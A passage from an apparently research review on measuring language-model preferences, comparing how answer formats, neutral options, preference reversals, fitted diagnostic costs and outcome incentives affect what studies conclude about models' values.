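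For the preferences that distinguish one model from another, the shared variance was 0.028, the format-specific variance 0.196 and the noise between runs 0.328. The formula then gives these coefficients:

| Formats | Runs of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.109 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.124 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |

The row with five formats and five runs describes Hung's design. Doubling the number of formats would raise its coefficient by nearly half, while doubling the runs would barely raise it. Reaching 0.8, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

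Differences in precision between the formats don't explain the low agreement. After excluding noise between runs, 87.6% of the variance between models depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation gave more than 36.5% only one time in twenty.

Formats with nearly the same question did give similar results. Averaged over the models, the outcome scores from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. The negative correlation may come from a mistake in the verbal ramp, because Hung had to write the favourable end of that scale himself, and he concedes that his checks can't fully rule out an error. The estimate of 38 formats is also rough, because it treats the five formats as a random draw from many possible ones,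 although they are closer to three distinct kinds.

Agreement varied widely by outcome. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. No measurable variance between models persisted across formats for four outcomes: deletion of the model's weights, a reduction in its computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. Each estimate is based on only five models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

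A zero here doesn't mean that the models are indifferent. If all five strongly opposed deletion in every format, there would be no differences between them to measure, and the coefficient would still be zero. The overall coefficient has the same limitation, because it leaves out any ranking that the models have in common. Hung's table of variances gives 0.188 for that common ranking and 0.312 for the way it changes with the format. Including both, the coefficient for one format with unlimited runs becomes

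(0.028 + 0.188) / (0.028 + 0.188 + 0.196 + 0.312) = 0.30

A single format therefore reveals more about how one model ranks the outcomes than the figure of 0.124 suggests, though still not much.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should act and when they should ask first, found that some models are far less sensitive to format than others. It put the same 48 questions to ten models in five formats. How often a model chose to act changed between formats by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS 20B. Models that repeated their answers more often within a format also changed less between formats, with a rank correlation of −0.73 (0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated, and −1 that one reversed the other). Researchers can therefore expect more agreement across formats from a more repeatable model, but they still have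 to try a second format to find out whether a particular model follows the pattern.

### Ratings, choices and free text

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared formats on a larger scale, with 5,144 situations and 35 configurations of models with public weights. A configuration is a model with fixed settings. Fifteen of the 35 used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The situations came from four collections covering social life, everyday dilemmas, moral choices and risks from AI.

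Each configuration rated the proposed responses to a situation one at a time. It then chose between two responses at a time, with each pair shown in both orders. Next, it wrote its own answer without seeing the proposals. Finally, it chose between its own answer and each proposed response. The temperature was 0, with one sample per prompt.

Chetvergov and colleagues count a relation as supported only if at least 80% of the answers in every collection are usable, the effect is statistically significant, and its direction is the same across the collections.

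| Relation | Configurations with an estimate | Configurations with a supported result | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The higher-rated response wins the forced choice | 17 | 10 | 73% of choices |
| The model's own answer beats the proposed responses | 24 | 17 | 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Ratings and choices express the same values | 17 | 0 | Rank correlation of 0.73 |
| Ratings and free text express the same values | 18 | 0 | Rank correlation of 0.43 |
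| Choices and free text express the same values | 23 | 0 | Rank correlation of 0.50 |

Tied ratings count as half in the 73%, so chance would be 50%. All 17 configurations with an estimate were above chance in every collection, and the ten that passed every check were all instruction-tuned. This is good evidence that ratings predict choices in these ten, although they still chose the lower-rated response fairly often.

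The zeros in the last three rows mean that the study couldn't establish these relations, not that it found them to be absent. To compare values, Chetvergov and colleagues used a program that assigns each text a profile of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. It found no values in almost half of the free answers, so no configuration had enough usable profiles in all four collections.

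In one example, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its forced choices. When the model wrote its own answer, it concentrated on legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the value profiles from the three formats would hide these differences.

Models' preference for their own answers is the strongest relation in the study and the hardest to interpret. All 17 configurations that met the reporting requirements showed it, even though a choice that changed with the order counted as zero. A model might pick its own answer because it reflects the model's values, is more complete than the proposals, or is written in a familiar style. Comparing the model's own answer with another model's answer of similar length and quality would help separate these explanations.

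### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

One gamble gives a 90% chance of $4 and another gives a 20% chance of $18, so each is worth $3.60 on average. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer gamble from such a pair but ask a higher selling price for the riskier one. This is called a preference reversal because the choice and the prices imply opposite rankings.

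Testing a language model for reversals is complicated by the randomness of its answers. Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v the probability that it gets the higher price. If the researcher pairs choices with prices at random, they disagree at the rate

I = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, the rate is 0.59. But a model that chose and priced at random would have a rate of 0.5 without any systematic reversal. The difference between c and v is therefore more informative. In the example it is 0.45, which is the lowest rate of disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce.

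An informal experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of gambles, sampling each question ten times. At the lowest reasoning settings, choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time, and the unavoidable part averaged 34.2%. At the highest settings, these figures fell to 30.7% and 27.1%. With only ten samples, chance alone could produce an unavoidable part of up to about 16% for a pair with no reversal, so the true figures are probably lower.

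But chance doesn't explain the direction of the disagreements. In about four fifths of them, at both reasoning settings, the models chose the safer gamble but put the higher price on the riskier one, as people do. There was little disagreement when one gamble was clearly better than the other. Perhaps the models focus more on the prize when asked for a price and more on the chance of winning when asked to choose. They may also have learned the pattern from texts about the original experiments.

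Ford and colleagues compared stated prices using questions that all asked for money. Here the format changes from a choice to a price, and when the two disagree, the format can determine which option a user gets. A business that uses a model both to recommend which customer to call first and to put a value on each customer could receive two conflicting rankings.

### What happens when the model can decline to choose

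A forced choice makes a model pick an option even when it has no preference or needs more information. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects the agreement between stated and revealed preferences. For stated preferences, they asked 24 models to compare 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The revealed preferences came from 3,000 concrete dilemmas about AI, in which each action favours some values over others. In some conditions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

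Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers, ranked the values by the remaining answers, and calculated the rank correlation between each model's stated and revealed rankings.

| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between the rankings | Correlation of agreement with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| In neither format | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
| Only in the abstract comparisons | Higher for most models | 0.58 |
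| In both formats | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Llama 3.1 405B's correlation, for example, rose from about 0.2 in the first condition to about 0.7 in the second. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that neutral answers remove the weak comparisons and leave the strong ones, which are more likely to carry over to the dilemmas. The increase supports their explanation, because discarding answers normally makes a ranking noisier, which should lower the correlation.

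In the third condition, models often picked a winner in too few pairs to rank all the values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and at least 15 of these must have a winner to connect all the values. If a model is neutral on 90% of the pairs, only 12 remain. Some models also gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. In these cases, a correlation near zero may reflect missing information instead of a real conflict between the rankings.

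The choice of format can easily affect a broader conclusion, as the last column of the table shows for the 16 models with a score on a general index of capabilities. Only in the second condition was there a statistically significant correlation between that score and how consistently the models acted with their stated values. A researcher could therefore report that more capable models are more consistent after using that condition alone, but not after using either of the other two.

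Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and agreement fell for the Claude models. The results suggest that the gap doesn't arise only because the model's values are missing from the prompt.

### Fitted costs and medical decisions

Preferences fitted to a model's decisions may predict its choices better than its stated preferences do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* using medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

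For each case, they asked a model how likely the patient was to have the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. If p is the stated probability, the expected costs are

- (1 − p) × c(FP) for diagnosing the condition, where c(FP) is the cost of a false alarm
- p × c(FN) for ruling it out, where c(FN) is the cost of a missed case
- c(defer) for deferring.

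The fit estimates the costs that best explain the decisions, assuming that the model usually picks the lowest-cost action and that its errors follow the softmax formula. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful because their unit is arbitrary, as it is for utility.

Suppose a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm. Expected loss is lowest if the model rules out the condition when its probability is below 0.125, defers when it is between 0.125 and 0.5, and diagnoses the condition when it is above 0.5. We can therefore infer these ratios from the probabilities at which a model switches between actions.

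This works only if the stated probability is the one the model acts on. A model that cannot defer and starts diagnosing at a stated probability of 0.2 appears to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it acts as though that probability were 0.4, the ratio is only 1.5. Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of asking for probabilities and reported no significant change.

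They then checked how often decisions matched the lowest-cost action under the fitted costs, and they describe the consistency as substantial but imperfect. In a harder test, they changed the prompt, either giving the model a more accurate probability or telling it which costs to use, and compared the improvement in its decisions with the improvement that the fitted costs predicted. The fitted costs were useful for predicting how much a model would gain from adopting better costs, even though its decisions didn't follow the fitted costs perfectly.

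The models' own descriptions of how they trade off missed cases against false alarms were less reliable. All the models struggled to state the trade-off that explained their decisions, and to adopt one specified in a prompt. A hospital that wants to know how a model makes this trade-off should therefore test its decisions as well as ask it. But these trade-offs describe diagnosis in four simplified tasks, so good predictions there don't establish a general ranking of outcomes like the one in *Utility Engineering*.

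### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*Utility Engineering* drew attention because its rankings of outcomes might reveal goals that a model would act on. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank higher. It used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over outcomes that involved saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out forced choices, so the preferences were highly repeatable within that format.

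The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Each task had one version with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and another with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

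If the utilities worked as incentives, texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. The researchers also changed the prompts in other ways to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the panel could detect the difference.

| Text that the win rate describes | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | Written for a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
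| Written after an appeal for maximum effort | Written without the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Written as a "world-class" expert | Written as a "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | Written with no outcome specified | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no clear difference to quality in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort made a clear difference in 25. These results leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes. Any effect of the utilities on quality was therefore small.

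The researchers answer several objections to this result, including that the outcomes may not have differed enough in utility. Larger differences did not reliably produce higher win rates, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. The win rate did reach 57.3% in the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences, but that increase came entirely from the political policies.

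The models had room to improve on what they wrote under the ordinary prompt, since texts written after an appeal for effort easily beat those texts. Texts written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the same kind of comparison. Allowing the models to reason in the essay task, which gave them time to consider what was at stake, made no difference. The researchers also argue against the suggestion that the models recognised the competition as fictional, because harmful outcomes changed the writing under the same kind of prompt and the models rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning.

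These replies make a strong case that the fitted utilities don't act as incentives for better writing. But the result with harmful outcomes limits this conclusion, because it shows that an outcome can affect quality. The researchers picked outcomes that the models had probably learned to avoid in training, and didn't measure the utilities of those outcomes. Very low utilities might therefore affect quality even if ordinary differences in utility don't.

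The result also leaves open whether preferences affect decisions. Developers train models to write well whatever the purpose, and the prompts told the models to concentrate on the task, so a model that writes equally good essays for two countries could still favour one of them when a charity asks where to send money. The paper cites a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *GYROval* cites weaker evidence from Kovač and colleagues, who found a correlation below 0.3 between measured values and behaviour in a donation task.

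### Is forced choice still a valid method?

Defenders of forced choice point out that psychologists and economists routinely use it with people. They argue that omitting a neutral option does no harm, because indifference shows up as an even split once the researcher balances the order of the options.

The use of forced choices in human research is a good defence of the method for measuring choices between two options. It is less convincing when the model would have answered "Depends", because an even split could then come from a model that prefers privacy in some situations and truthfulness in others. Researchers who study people also don't treat a hypothetical answer as proof of what someone would do. Economists often pay participants according to one of their choices so that the answer has a real consequence, and preference reversals were first found in people. Each claim about a model's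 behaviour therefore still needs its own test.

Removing the forced choice doesn't always make preferences disappear. *GYROval* reviews studies with conflicting results. In one, answers to survey questions became almost random after the researchers corrected for order and labels. In another, cultural differences grew stronger when the models could answer freely. In a third, answers were fairly consistent in both formats.

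A stronger defence is that preferences can depend on context and still be real. A sensible speaker might prefer the dentist joke at a wedding and the ghost joke at a comedy club. The deployment contexts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, such as a news article or a school essay, could also give a model a reason to choose differently. Hung reports that changing the context in that study altered the models' exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47. But asking for a rating instead of a letter in the same context gives a model no similar reason to change its ranking.

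To support this defence, a researcher would need to show that preferences measured in one context predict behaviour in that context under a different format. For the jokes, the researcher could fit one set of scores to forced choices about weddings and another to forced choices about comedy clubs. The model would then write wedding speeches and comedy routines, with all the jokes available, and the researcher would count which ones it used. Real preferences that depend on context should produce this pattern:

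| Source of the scores | Prediction of jokes in wedding speeches | Prediction of jokes in comedy routines |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices about weddings | Good | Poor |
| Forced choices about comedy clubs | Poor | Good |

The pattern would have to hold for new wordings and jokes. If both sets of scores predicted both kinds of writing equally well, a single ranking would be enough, and the differences between contexts in the forced choices would probably be noise. If neither set predicted either kind of writing, the forced choices would be repeatable answers to one kind of question, with no evidence that they relate to what the model writes.
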